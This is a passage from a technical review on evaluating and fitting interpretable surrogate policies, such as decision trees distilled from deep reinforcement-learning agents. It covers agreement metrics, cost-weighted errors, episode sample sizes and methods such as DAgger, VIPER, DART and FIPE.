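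Such percentages also depend heavily on the teacher's score, and this DQN was one of the study's weaker agents. If it earned 40 points, the regression's surplus would be 39 points. A 39-point surplus over a teacher that earned 250 would be only 16%. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also describes a LunarLander teacher that did much worse than the tree fitted to it, and suggests that the teacher was overfitted and the simpler tree generalized better.

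An earlier version of the method shows mismatches between agreement and score in both directions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) grouped recorded states by how much each feature contributed to the teacher's choice, with one group per action, and fitted surrogates to one boundary state between each pair of groups. This gave only 36 training examples for the nine actions of the Atari game MsPacman and 153 for the 18 actions of RoadRunner. In MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with its teacher in 82.9% of states but scored far lower. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed in only 54.7% but scored slightly higher than its teacher.

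Some of the disagreements in RoadRunner may have been harmless. Atari action sets often include the same movement twice, with and without the fire button. When the button has no effect and the surrogate and teacher choose different versions of the same movement, this counts as a disagreement but changes nothing on the screen. Comparing the states that the two actions lead to would avoid counting these harmless differences.

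Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. One of Qian and colleagues' MsPacman teachers chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a single-leaf tree matched it perfectly, a result they rightly treat as uninformative. In less extreme cases, one should compare the surrogate's agreement rate with that of a baseline that always chooses the teacher's most common action. If a teacher fires its main engine in 5% of states, a surrogate that never fires it can still agree 95% of the time.

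Reporting agreement separately for each action would show whether a surrogate reproduces some actions less well than others. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) does this for logical rules extracted from an agent that drives through an intersection. The rules accounted well for the agent's choices to slow down and speed up, but less well for its choices to do neither.

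### Regression on action numbers

Qian and colleagues' linear regression did worst in LunarLander, earning −1,471% of the DQN's return. The software numbers the lander's four actions: 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. The regression predicts this number from the state and rounds it to the nearest action. If the teacher fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 2, which fires the main engine. Renumbering the actions would produce a different surrogate, even with the same task and teacher.

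The surrogate's fitted formula responds little to the lander's condition. With no sideways motion or rotation and both legs off the ground, its output is roughly 2.18 − 1.19y, where y is the height. The output rounds to 1 from the starting height of about 1.4 until the height falls to about 0.57, so the surrogate fires the left engine for more than half of the descent and then switches to the main engine. Tilting the lander by a full radian changes the output by only 0.08, so the surrogate hardly ever corrects a tilt. The speed of descent has even less effect, although Qian and colleagues' own analysis found that this feature influenced the teacher most.

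The paper calls regression on action numbers "ill-posed" and attributes the collapse to errors that accumulate until the lander crashes. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, the same method earned almost no reward.

### Returns from many starting states

A single average return can hide large differences between situations. Dahlin and colleagues therefore compared teacher and surrogate from a grid of starting states, 400 in Mountain Car and 625 in Cart Pole. They ran both policies from each state and calculated

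$$\frac{\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\hat V_{\pi}(s_i)-\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s_i)\big)^2}}{\max_s|\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s)|}$$

where m is the number of starting states and each V̂ is the return that a policy earned from that state. Unlike an error in Q-values, this measure includes the consequences of the surrogate's own actions. A surrogate that does better than its teacher from half of the states and worse from the rest could match it in average return, but it would have a large error here.

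In Mountain Car, Dahlin and colleagues found that this measure predicted the trees' scores less well than action agreement did. But predicting scores is a questionable test for a measure of fidelity. The teacher averaged −154 points, and some of the deeper trees slightly outscored it. Outscoring the teacher increases this error, as it should if the aim is to reproduce the teacher. The measure's real weaknesses are that it can't distinguish two routes with the same return, and that it gives every starting state equal weight, however rarely the teacher visits that state.

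Test data can also be too similar to training data. In their experiment with a racing game, they split individual video frames at random between the two, but the car always started at the same point on a track. A test frame may therefore have been nearly identical to a training frame from another lap, so the near-perfect agreement of the deeper trees is little evidence of how they would behave in unfamiliar situations. Holding out whole episodes helps only if those episodes differ from the ones used for training.

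### Separate scores for actions, trajectories and endings

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate that predicts a whole episode, including the agent's actions and the environment's responses. It is meant to find situations where a trained agent fails, such as a parking layout or a sharp bend, without simulating every candidate. They measured its accuracy in three ways on tasks that involved parking, keeping a simulated human body upright, and driving a car from camera images (DonkeyCar).

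| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the predicted actions | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Trajectory error after 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Error if one predicts no movement | 1.29 | 1.96 | 1.03 |
| Error if one predicts the average training trajectory | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation of predicted and real episode length | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

The surrogate predicted actions worst in DonkeyCar but predicted episode lengths best there. In Humanoid, it predicted actions well and episode lengths poorly, partly because 93% of episodes ran to the time limit, which left little variation to predict. A single fidelity score would have hidden these differences.

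In Humanoid, the surrogate's error of 0.48 is well below 1.96 but close to the 0.53 obtained by predicting the average trajectory every time. Over 30 steps, the surrogate improved on this baseline by about 9% in Humanoid, 8% in DonkeyCar and 32% in Parking. Xu and colleagues computed the error for the mean of several imagined episodes. Averaging usually lowers squared error, so a single imagined episode would probably do worse.

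This accuracy was enough to find new failures. Of 50 situations proposed by the best version for each task, between 12 and 22 on average were new failures when run in the simulator. The surrogate only has to rank risky situations above safe ones, because the simulator then checks which ones are failures. In DonkeyCar, the imagined car sometimes kept driving after the real one had crashed, so the surrogate could not be used alone to estimate how often the agent crashes.

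Xu and colleagues also found that the surrogate must be compared with the right version of the teacher. Their data was recorded while the agents were still training. When they reran the recorded situations with the finished agents, the outcome switched between success and failure in 2% of cases in Parking, 8% in Humanoid and 10% in DonkeyCar.

### A test procedure

No single number covers every way in which two policies can differ. For a surrogate that is meant to reproduce its teacher, these measurements together cover most of them:

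1. Run the finished teacher on new episodes and check in every state whether the surrogate would choose the same action. Record the agreement for each action and the share of episodes without any disagreement.
2. Let the surrogate act, and query the teacher in every state it reaches.
3. Weight each disagreement by the return it would lose.
4. Start both policies from the same state with the same random seed. Record when they first diverge and how far apart they get.
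5. Over many episodes, compare the full distributions of returns and of visited states.

| Measurement | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the teacher's states | Wrong choices in the teacher's usual situations | How the surrogate copes after a mistake |
| Agreement on the surrogate's states | Further errors after it leaves the teacher's path | Situations that only the teacher reaches, and how much each error matters |
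| Disagreement weighted by cost | Rare errors that decide an episode | Different behavior that earns the same return |
| Paired episodes | When and how the two diverge | Whether two randomized policies behave alike overall |
| Distribution of returns | Occasional failures behind a good average | Different routes to the same score |
| Visited states | Different routes, and regions that only one policy enters | The order of events |

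Either of the two agreement rates can be the higher one. A surrogate that drives into a ditch after one wrong turn may spend the rest of the episode in a state where the teacher would also do nothing. It then agrees with the teacher at almost every step of its own path, even though it has failed the episode.

**Weighting by cost.** For N episodes played by the surrogate, the weighted disagreement is

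$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\Big[Q^{\pi}_t\big(s_t^{(n)},\pi(s_t^{(n)})\big)-Q^{\pi}_t\big(s_t^{(n)},\hat\pi(s_t^{(n)})\big)\Big]$$

If these are the true Q-values of a deterministic teacher, the lemma of Bastani and colleagues given in the first section implies that the average estimates how much return the surrogate loses, so one can check it against the measured difference in returns. If the two disagree by more than chance would explain, the teacher network's Q-values are unreliable. One can then reset the simulator to some of the states where the two policies choose different actions, try each policy's action there, let the teacher continue, and compare the returns.

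The lemma requires states from the surrogate's own episodes. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a tree that manages the load on a language-model service. The study weights each of the tree's errors by the loss it causes and by how often the optimal policy visits the state where it occurs. The total may differ from the tree's actual loss because the tree may visit other states, so the study also runs the tree in simulation.

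**Pairing episodes.** *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) estimates the distance between two policies' trajectories from N pairs of runs with a common starting state:

$$\hat D=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{t}\big\lVert s_t^{(n)}-\hat s_t^{(n)}\big\rVert$$

Each pair of runs can share the same random events or have independent ones. With shared events, two identical deterministic policies have a distance of exactly zero. With independent events, even two runs of the teacher differ, so one should compare such runs to measure how much distance to expect by chance. Using the same seed keeps the random events aligned only as long as both runs draw their random numbers in the same order. In a traffic simulator, the order may start to differ soon after the two cars separate.

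A large distance between a teacher run and a surrogate run doesn't always mean the policies behave differently overall. If a randomized teacher passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, two of its own runs will often be far apart. For such a teacher, one has to compare distributions of runs.

The total variation distance between two trajectory distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that it also equals the largest difference between the two policies' average scores, over all scoring functions that map a trajectory to a number from 0 to 1. The difference in averages for any one scoring function is therefore a lower bound on the distance. If the teacher passes on the left in 50% of episodes and the surrogate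 in 80%, the distance is at least 0.3, even if their returns are identical.

These tests can show that two policies differ, but matching on a few scores can't prove that they are equivalent. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which studies how to judge learned simulators, calls fully matching trajectory distributions infeasible in large or continuous state spaces. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) defines equivalence more modestly, within a tolerance and relative to a stated set of probes. For a surrogate, the probes could be the starting states, disturbances and scores in the test. They should include situations the teacher rarely meets if users will rely on the surrogate there.

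Comparing the states that the surrogate and teacher visit is particularly useful. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that if two policies visit every state-action pair equally often, they reach the same states and act identically in them. With continuous states, one can only approximate this comparison. Comparing one feature at a time is not enough, since two policies may have the same distribution of speeds and the same distribution of positions but drive fast in different places. One could instead train a classifier to distinguish the surrogate's state-action pairs from the teacher's. If it does better than chance on new episodes, the policies differ.

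For explanations, one can sometimes check each case instead of using an average. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses a distilled tree to explain an agent's action only when the tree chooses the same action. This filter removes explanations of actions the agent didn't take, but the tree may still have reached the same action by a different rule.

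### A strong correlation, a perfect score and a different motion

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) reports several of these measures for one surrogate. The teacher balances a pole on a cart with a continuous force between −3 and 3. The surrogate is a regression tree of depth 7, which can output at most 128 different forces. To help the tree, Al-Tamari and Kadour added a feature that combines the pole's angle with its angular velocity, and they disturbed the teacher's actions during recording so that the data would include recoveries.

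The paper lists R² and mean squared error as measures of fidelity but treats success in play as the main criterion. It calls the correlation between the tree's forces and the teacher's strong but doesn't give the R² in the text. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, so its return exactly matched the teacher's.

The trajectories still differed. The teacher held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree rapidly reversed its force and swung the pole back and forth between two angles. Al-Tamari and Kadour point out that this chattering could wear out real hardware. They found it by plotting the pole's angle and the force while each policy acted on its own. It was not visible in the return or the correlation.

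Al-Tamari and Kadour put the swing at about 0.5 radians to either side, but an episode fails beyond 0.2095 radians, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. They also say the result proves the system stable. A finite set of simulated episodes can't prove stability, though it can put an upper bound on the tree's likely failure rate.

High R² can be uninformative in ordinary prediction tasks too. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that some matched the network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogates missed the part of the network's behavior that made its predictions better than a simple model's.

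### How many episodes are enough?

Suppose a surrogate fails in an unknown share q of episodes. The probability of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For Al-Tamari and Kadour's 50 successful episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 episodes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree also had a perfect score over 50 games, but a formal check then found a way for it to miss the ball.

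The same rule applies to disagreements, but only if the trials are independent. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the teacher in all 12,000 states from 60 episodes of 200 steps. Treating the states as independent would limit the disagreement rate to 3/12,000, or 0.025%. But successive states are similar, and one unusual situation can affect a whole episode. A surrogate that disagrees at every step in 4% of episodes and never in the rest has a disagreement rate of 4%, which is 160 times that limit. It would still have a 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9%, chance of showing no disagreement in 60 episodes.

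Counting episodes avoids this mistake because it requires no assumption about how errors within an episode depend on each other. Observing no disagreements in sixty episodes puts an upper bound of 5% on the share of episodes with any disagreement. If the teacher and surrogate are deterministic, the same bound applies to the probability that they diverge at any point in an episode, which is usually the more useful quantity.

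When there are some disagreements, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent observations:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Here m is the number of steps per episode and r is the correlation between disagreements in the same episode. With r = 0.1, the 12,000 states give about as precise an estimate as 574 independent ones. To measure how much the agreement rate varies, one can resample whole episodes many times. If the same episodes were used to choose the best of several surrogates, the final estimate should use new ones.

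### Does a proof about the surrogate hold for the network?

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used decision trees as surrogates to verify a team of drones. In the main experiment, five simulated drones exchange messages and try to capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid within 200 steps. A separate tree imitates each drone's network. The trees have about 1,800 leaves each and agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out states, compared with 78.2% for trees given only the raw observations.

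They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random transitions. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. They then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to check whether the results also held for the networks.

| Event during an episode | Calculated from the tree model | Measured for the networks |
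|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| The drones make a coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Each difference exceeds the margin Farooq and Iqbal give for it, although they say the differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The differences for collisions and boundary crossings are only slightly larger than their margins, but the difference for separation is about twice its margin, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Comparing rates in percentage points can also make the rates of rare events look more alike than they are. For example, a collision rate of 0.9% would be only 0.6 points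 above the calculated 0.3%, but three times as high.

Agreement of 97.9% could not have guaranteed this result. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case limit that follows from the bound Tε on the chance of divergence. If the tree model has a probability p of some bad event, the network's probability is at most

$$p+T\varepsilon=0.003+200\times0.021\approx4.2$$

which is useless, as they acknowledge, because no probability exceeds 1. The limit is really weaker still. The 2.1% is the disagreement rate of a single drone, and the team leaves its path when any of the five drones does, so the second term should be up to five times as large. Even for one drone, guaranteeing a collision rate below their 1% threshold would require a disagreement rate of at most 0.0035% per step.

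Their explanation for the close match is that the disagreements occurred where they did little harm. Only 7% were in states where another drone was within two cells, while 68% were in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range. This would explain why the safety figures match better than the target-capture figures, which depend more on communication. The explanation is partial, because a disagreement far from any other drone can still lead to a later collision.

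The model that PRISM analyzes also differs from the trees. At each leaf, it takes the tree's action with an average probability of 0.94 and a random action otherwise. To check for collisions, it includes only two drones at a time and replaces the others with statistical estimates from 1,000 episodes. Farooq and Iqbal put the largest error from these estimates at 0.08 points per pair, or 1.68 points over the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They conclude that the total would stay well below the 1% threshold, but the 1.68-point error alone exceeds it. Running the trees themselves in the simulator would help separate this modeling error from the difference between trees and networks.

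Farooq and Iqbal state that they verify an abstraction rather than the networks, and rely on simulation to connect the two. But simulating the networks for 10,000 episodes already gives direct evidence that their collision rate is about 0.2%, and the calculation for the trees adds little to that estimate. The calculation is much more valuable if the trees replace the networks on the drones, because then the only remaining question is whether the model describes the trees and their environment correctly.

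The calculation is also easy to repeat for other conditions. The published results assume that drones start at random positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered starts could give different risks. PRISM can recompute the probabilities for clustered starts without new trees, but applying the new figures to the networks would require simulating the networks again under the same conditions.

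## How can a surrogate be fitted so that it reproduces behavior?

Collecting training data in the states that a surrogate reaches helps it handle its own mistakes. Giving more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm helps a small surrogate play well, but can make it less like its teacher.

### Querying the teacher in the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to close the gap between the states in the data and the states the surrogate visits. It works in rounds:

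1. Let the teacher play, and record its states and actions.
2. Fit a surrogate to all the data collected so far.
3. Let this surrogate play, and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the teacher for the action it would take in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

If a Cart Pole tree lets the pole lean too far, the next round's data will contain steep leans, each labeled with the push the teacher would have made. When the teacher is a person rather than a network, this labeling takes the most effort. *Physical AI* describes a variant, ThriftyDAgger, that uses the teacher only in unfamiliar or risky states.

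The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the error rate of the surrogate from round i on the states it visits itself. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the lowest error rate that any single policy in the class achieves on the pooled states of all N rounds. A fitting method has "no regret" if the average of the $\varepsilon_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon^*$ by at most some amount $\kappa_N$ that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The best surrogate is at least as good as the average one, so

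$$\min_i \varepsilon_i\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i\;\le\;\varepsilon^*+\kappa_N$$

The best surrogate loses at most $uT(\varepsilon^*+\kappa_N)$, where u is again the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher then takes over. With T = 200, u = 5 and $\varepsilon^*$ = 1%, this bound approaches 10 points as N grows. The bound for behavior cloning with the same error rate on the teacher's states is 400 points.

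The loss grows only linearly with the horizon under three conditions. The teacher must be able to recover quickly, so that u stays small; some policy in the class must do well on all the pooled states; and the fitting method must be no-regret, which Ross and colleagues establish for strongly convex losses. Bastani and colleagues point out that decision trees don't meet the last condition, so DAgger has no such guarantee for trees.

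The number of rounds required is also large in theory. With a few episodes per round, the general result requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is a million in this example. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this number, and in practice they used 20 rounds.

One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. A linear controller steered from a small version of the screen image, and a person supplied the correct steering. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track.

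In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario stuck against one. The cloned surrogates often got stuck this way. Surrogates trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the teacher then labeled those situations with the right action, and the surrogates learned to get free. They covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

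In a much larger comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 surrogates, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, to existing agents. Surrogates trained with DAgger scored clearly higher than those trained with behavior cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots. The DAgger surrogates almost always matched the original agents on the control tasks but on average fell short of them on the robots.

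Most of these surrogates were too small to represent their teachers, so the favorable results for behavior cloning described earlier, which Li and Zhang also cite, don't apply here.

Kohler and colleagues measured return, so DAgger's advantage is less certain if the aim is to reproduce the teacher's exact trajectories. When the teacher and surrogate are both deterministic, the surrogate leaves the teacher's path only if it makes an error in a state the teacher visits. After 20 rounds of equal size, those states may make up just 5% of the data, and most of a small tree's leaves will cover other states. DAgger can still keep the surrogate close to the teacher's path by training it on the actions the teacher would take to return there. Adding new teacher episodes in every round would protect accuracy on the path.

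### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, collects data in the same way but gives each state the weight

$$w(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

For a teacher that takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the difference between the best and worst Q-values in the state. With two actions, it equals the action gap.

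Standard tree-fitting software minimizes a built-in measure of error, so VIPER applies its weights by changing the training data. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the pooled data, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight. A state with a weight of 5 appears about 50 times as often as one with a weight of 0.1. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

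The weight is an upper limit on the return lost by making a wrong choice in that state if the teacher then takes over. For no-regret learners, the bound on lost return therefore becomes T times the average weighted error, plus a constant, and no longer includes the factor u. This matters in tasks like Cart Pole, where a few states are so critical that u is as large as T, because the new bound stays small as long as the surrogate is accurate in those states.

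*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) replaces a worst-case bound based on the disagreement rate with one based on how much the teacher's action would gain at each disagreement. The new bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter, and it was informative in all 15 runs. The task had two rooms, a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate every return exactly.

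### How weighting can change a tree's split

Suppose a tree may ask only one question, and the data consist of 100 states from a driving task with two actions.

| Situation | States | Teacher's action | Action gap | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, slow | 60 | Accelerate | 0.1 | 10% |
| Clear road, fast | 30 | Brake | 0.1 | 5% |
| Car ahead, slow | 10 | Brake | 5 | 85% |

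Without weights, the best question is whether the car is going fast. The tree brakes if it is and accelerates if it isn't, which matches the teacher in 90 of the 100 states. CART, the algorithm VIPER uses, also chooses this question under its usual criterion, Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the actions in each leaf are. The impurity is 0.17 for the question about speed and 0.40 for the question about a car ahead.

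After resampling, states with a car ahead dominate the data. Splitting on speed now gives an impurity of 0.18, while splitting on whether there is a car ahead gives 0.07. The tree therefore uses the split with the lower impurity, braking when there is a car ahead and accelerating otherwise.

The unweighted tree's mistakes lose 10 × 5 = 50 points by the teacher's Q-values, and the weighted tree's lose 30 × 0.1 = 3. But weighting lowers action agreement from 90% to 70%, and the weighted tree never slows down on a clear road, though the teacher does. A tree with three leaves could test both conditions and match the teacher everywhere, so the conflict arises only because the tree is too small.

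### How VIPER compares with plain DAgger

Bastani and colleagues fitted trees of different depths to a DQN that played Pong perfectly. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Smaller trees are easier to read and verify. The robustness check took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's perfect-scoring tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's larger one. The trees have the same score, but this comparison doesn't show which chose the same actions as the network more often.

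VIPER does less well on some other tasks. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees matched their teacher in Cart Pole but scored 164 to the teacher's 283 in LunarLander, and 0.55 to the teacher's 0.97 in DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and open a door. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

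One weakness is that the weight depends on the worst action, even if no sensible surrogate would choose it. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10, although confusing the top two loses only 0.1. Some agents also have no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the agent gives each action, which measures how strongly the agent prefers an action but may not reflect how much return is at stake.

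### Adding noise to the teacher's actions

Letting a half-trained surrogate control a real robot may be dangerous. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds noise to the teacher's actions, so that the teacher has to demonstrate recoveries. It chooses the amount and direction of the noise to imitate the surrogate's errors.

The method first fits a surrogate to some recordings and measures how its actions differ from the teacher's. For continuous actions, it estimates the covariance of these differences:

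$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

The teacher then plays with random noise of this covariance added to its actions, scaled to match the error expected of the final surrogate. If the surrogate errs mostly in steering rather than braking, most of the noise goes into steering. The labels are still the actions the teacher intended, without the noise. For discrete actions, the teacher takes a random wrong action as often as the surrogate disagrees with it.

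Laskey and colleagues prove a limit on how much the surrogate's total error can differ between the noisy teacher's states and its own. If the error per step is at most 1, the difference is at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. Without noise, the divergence is infinite as soon as a surrogate can disagree with a deterministic teacher. Noise makes it finite, but not necessarily small. With two actions, 200 steps, a disagreement rate of 1% and matching noise, the divergence is about 11 and the bound is about 470, more than the 200 errors that are possible.

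On four simulated robots, *DART* matched DAgger's performance. On Humanoid it took a third of DAgger's computing time, because it didn't refit the surrogate after every episode. During data collection, *DART*'s noise reduced the teacher's reward by only 5%, while DAgger ran surrogates that earned over 80% less than the teacher. Noise of equal size in every direction did poorly. When a real robot had to reach a bottle behind other objects, *DART* raised the success rate from 49% with behavior cloning to 79%. Doubling the added noise lowered the rate to 72%.

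DAgger usually seems the better choice for a surrogate of a network in a simulator, because bad states do no damage there and a small tree is quick to refit. Random noise can't reproduce a systematic mistake, such as always steering too far left in one bend, and running the tree is the surest way to find the states that such a mistake leads to. Laskey and colleagues add that noise gives no benefit if the surrogate can represent the teacher perfectly and has enough data.

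### Rewarding agreement with the teacher

Liu, Chen and Tan (*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) criticize VIPER for optimizing for reward when its purpose is to explain the teacher. A rule that chooses a different action can't explain the teacher's choice, even if it performs well. They also argue that VIPER's resampling discards many rare but informative states.

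Their method, FIPE, scores a surrogate by its return minus a penalty for differing from the teacher:

$$U-\eta\,\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

U is the return from the current step onward, and η sets how much agreement matters. After each round, FIPE compares the old surrogate with one fitted to the new data and keeps whichever scores higher. It also maintains a ranked list of up to ten surrogates and drops the weakest after small tests.

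Liu, Chen and Tan tested this on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. The table gives averages over ten training runs for two battles, one with three units on each side and one with eight.

| Surrogate | Wins, 3 against 3 | Agreement | Wins, 8 against 8 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE, tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
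| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

In the small battle, VIPER's trees won as often as DAgger's but agreed with the teacher less, as one would expect if VIPER's weighting tolerates disagreements that have little effect on the outcome. FIPE's trees won more often and agreed with the teacher more than either. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from FIPE's penalty, because FIPE also added the ranked list.

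In the large battle, agreement with the teacher didn't predict behavior. All four surrogates agreed with the teacher in 76% to 80% of states, but their win rates ranged from under 1% to 79%. The support vector machine, a classifier that is more flexible than a tree but harder to read, won more than three times as often as FIPE's tree, even though it agreed with the teacher slightly less often. A penalty on the average difference in each state evidently doesn't ensure that a surrogate agrees with the teacher in the states that decide the battle.

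### Combining cost and resemblance on fixed recordings

DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher that can answer new queries. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method that needs only a fixed set of the teacher's episodes, with the Q-values of all actions in each state. Its objective rewards the surrogate for choosing actions with a high advantage and penalizes squared differences between the surrogate's action probabilities and the teacher's.

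The objective comes from a bound on the surrogate's return. If rewards are at most 1 per step,

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar A-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert\hat\pi-\pi\rVert_\infty^2$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and Ā is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in the teacher's states, which is zero or negative if the teacher is optimal. The last factor is the square of the largest total difference in action probabilities in any state.

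At γ = 0.99, the coefficient is 495,000, while no return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in every state. A simple surrogate will rarely achieve this. The algorithm also replaces the coefficient with an adjustable number, such as 0.01, and the worst state with a sum over recorded states. The bound therefore motivates the objective but doesn't guarantee the fitted surrogate's return.

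Dispoto and colleagues tested linear surrogates on a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which were designed to be equivalent. Behavior cloning penalizes a surrogate for choosing a different but equivalent action, whereas the advantage term does not. Adding that term raised the average return and made it less variable. In a version of Mountain Car where small errors mattered less, behavior cloning alone was enough.

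Dispoto and colleagues also applied the method to an agent that traded a financial asset. The linear surrogate's weights amounted to a simple rule of buying when the volume of offers to buy exceeds that of offers to sell, and selling in the opposite case. They take this rule as an account of what the agent had learned. But they judge the match by profit, and fitting a surrogate with an objective that rewards profitable actions could produce a profitable rule even if the agent relied on something else. Comparing the surrogate's trades with the agent's would help to settle this.

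### What distilled trees achieve now

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic used the method of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to fit trees with up to 1,024 leaves to ten trained agents. The table gives six of the results, with the spread of the returns.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
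|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Cart Pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

In both Acrobot and Pendulum, the tree's average return nearly matched its teacher's, but its returns varied much more, so the two policies probably don't behave alike in every episode.

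On the simulated robots, the trees earned about half of their teachers' returns, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to the limit on the number of leaves. Bastani and colleagues' earlier tree for HalfCheetah had nearly five times as many leaves and earned a return of 4,014, compared with its teacher's 4,189. But that teacher was much weaker than Ringer and Tokic's, so the closer match may not be due to size alone.

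In LunarLander, the tree beat its teacher by 84 points. Ringer and Tokic suspect overfitting. Another possible cause is that the teacher sometimes chose actions at random, as agents of its type often do, while the tree always took the most likely action. Garrido-Merchán treats this difference as a separate quantity that can help or hurt.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their best method counts how often the tree uses each node, removes the least-used nodes, and restores them if the return falls too far, because some rarely used nodes are crucial. For a LunarLander agent with continuous actions, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced the return from 90% of the teacher's to 78%. Because the method checks only return, it can remove a branch that produces distinctive behavior with little effect on return.

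### Policies that a small model can't represent

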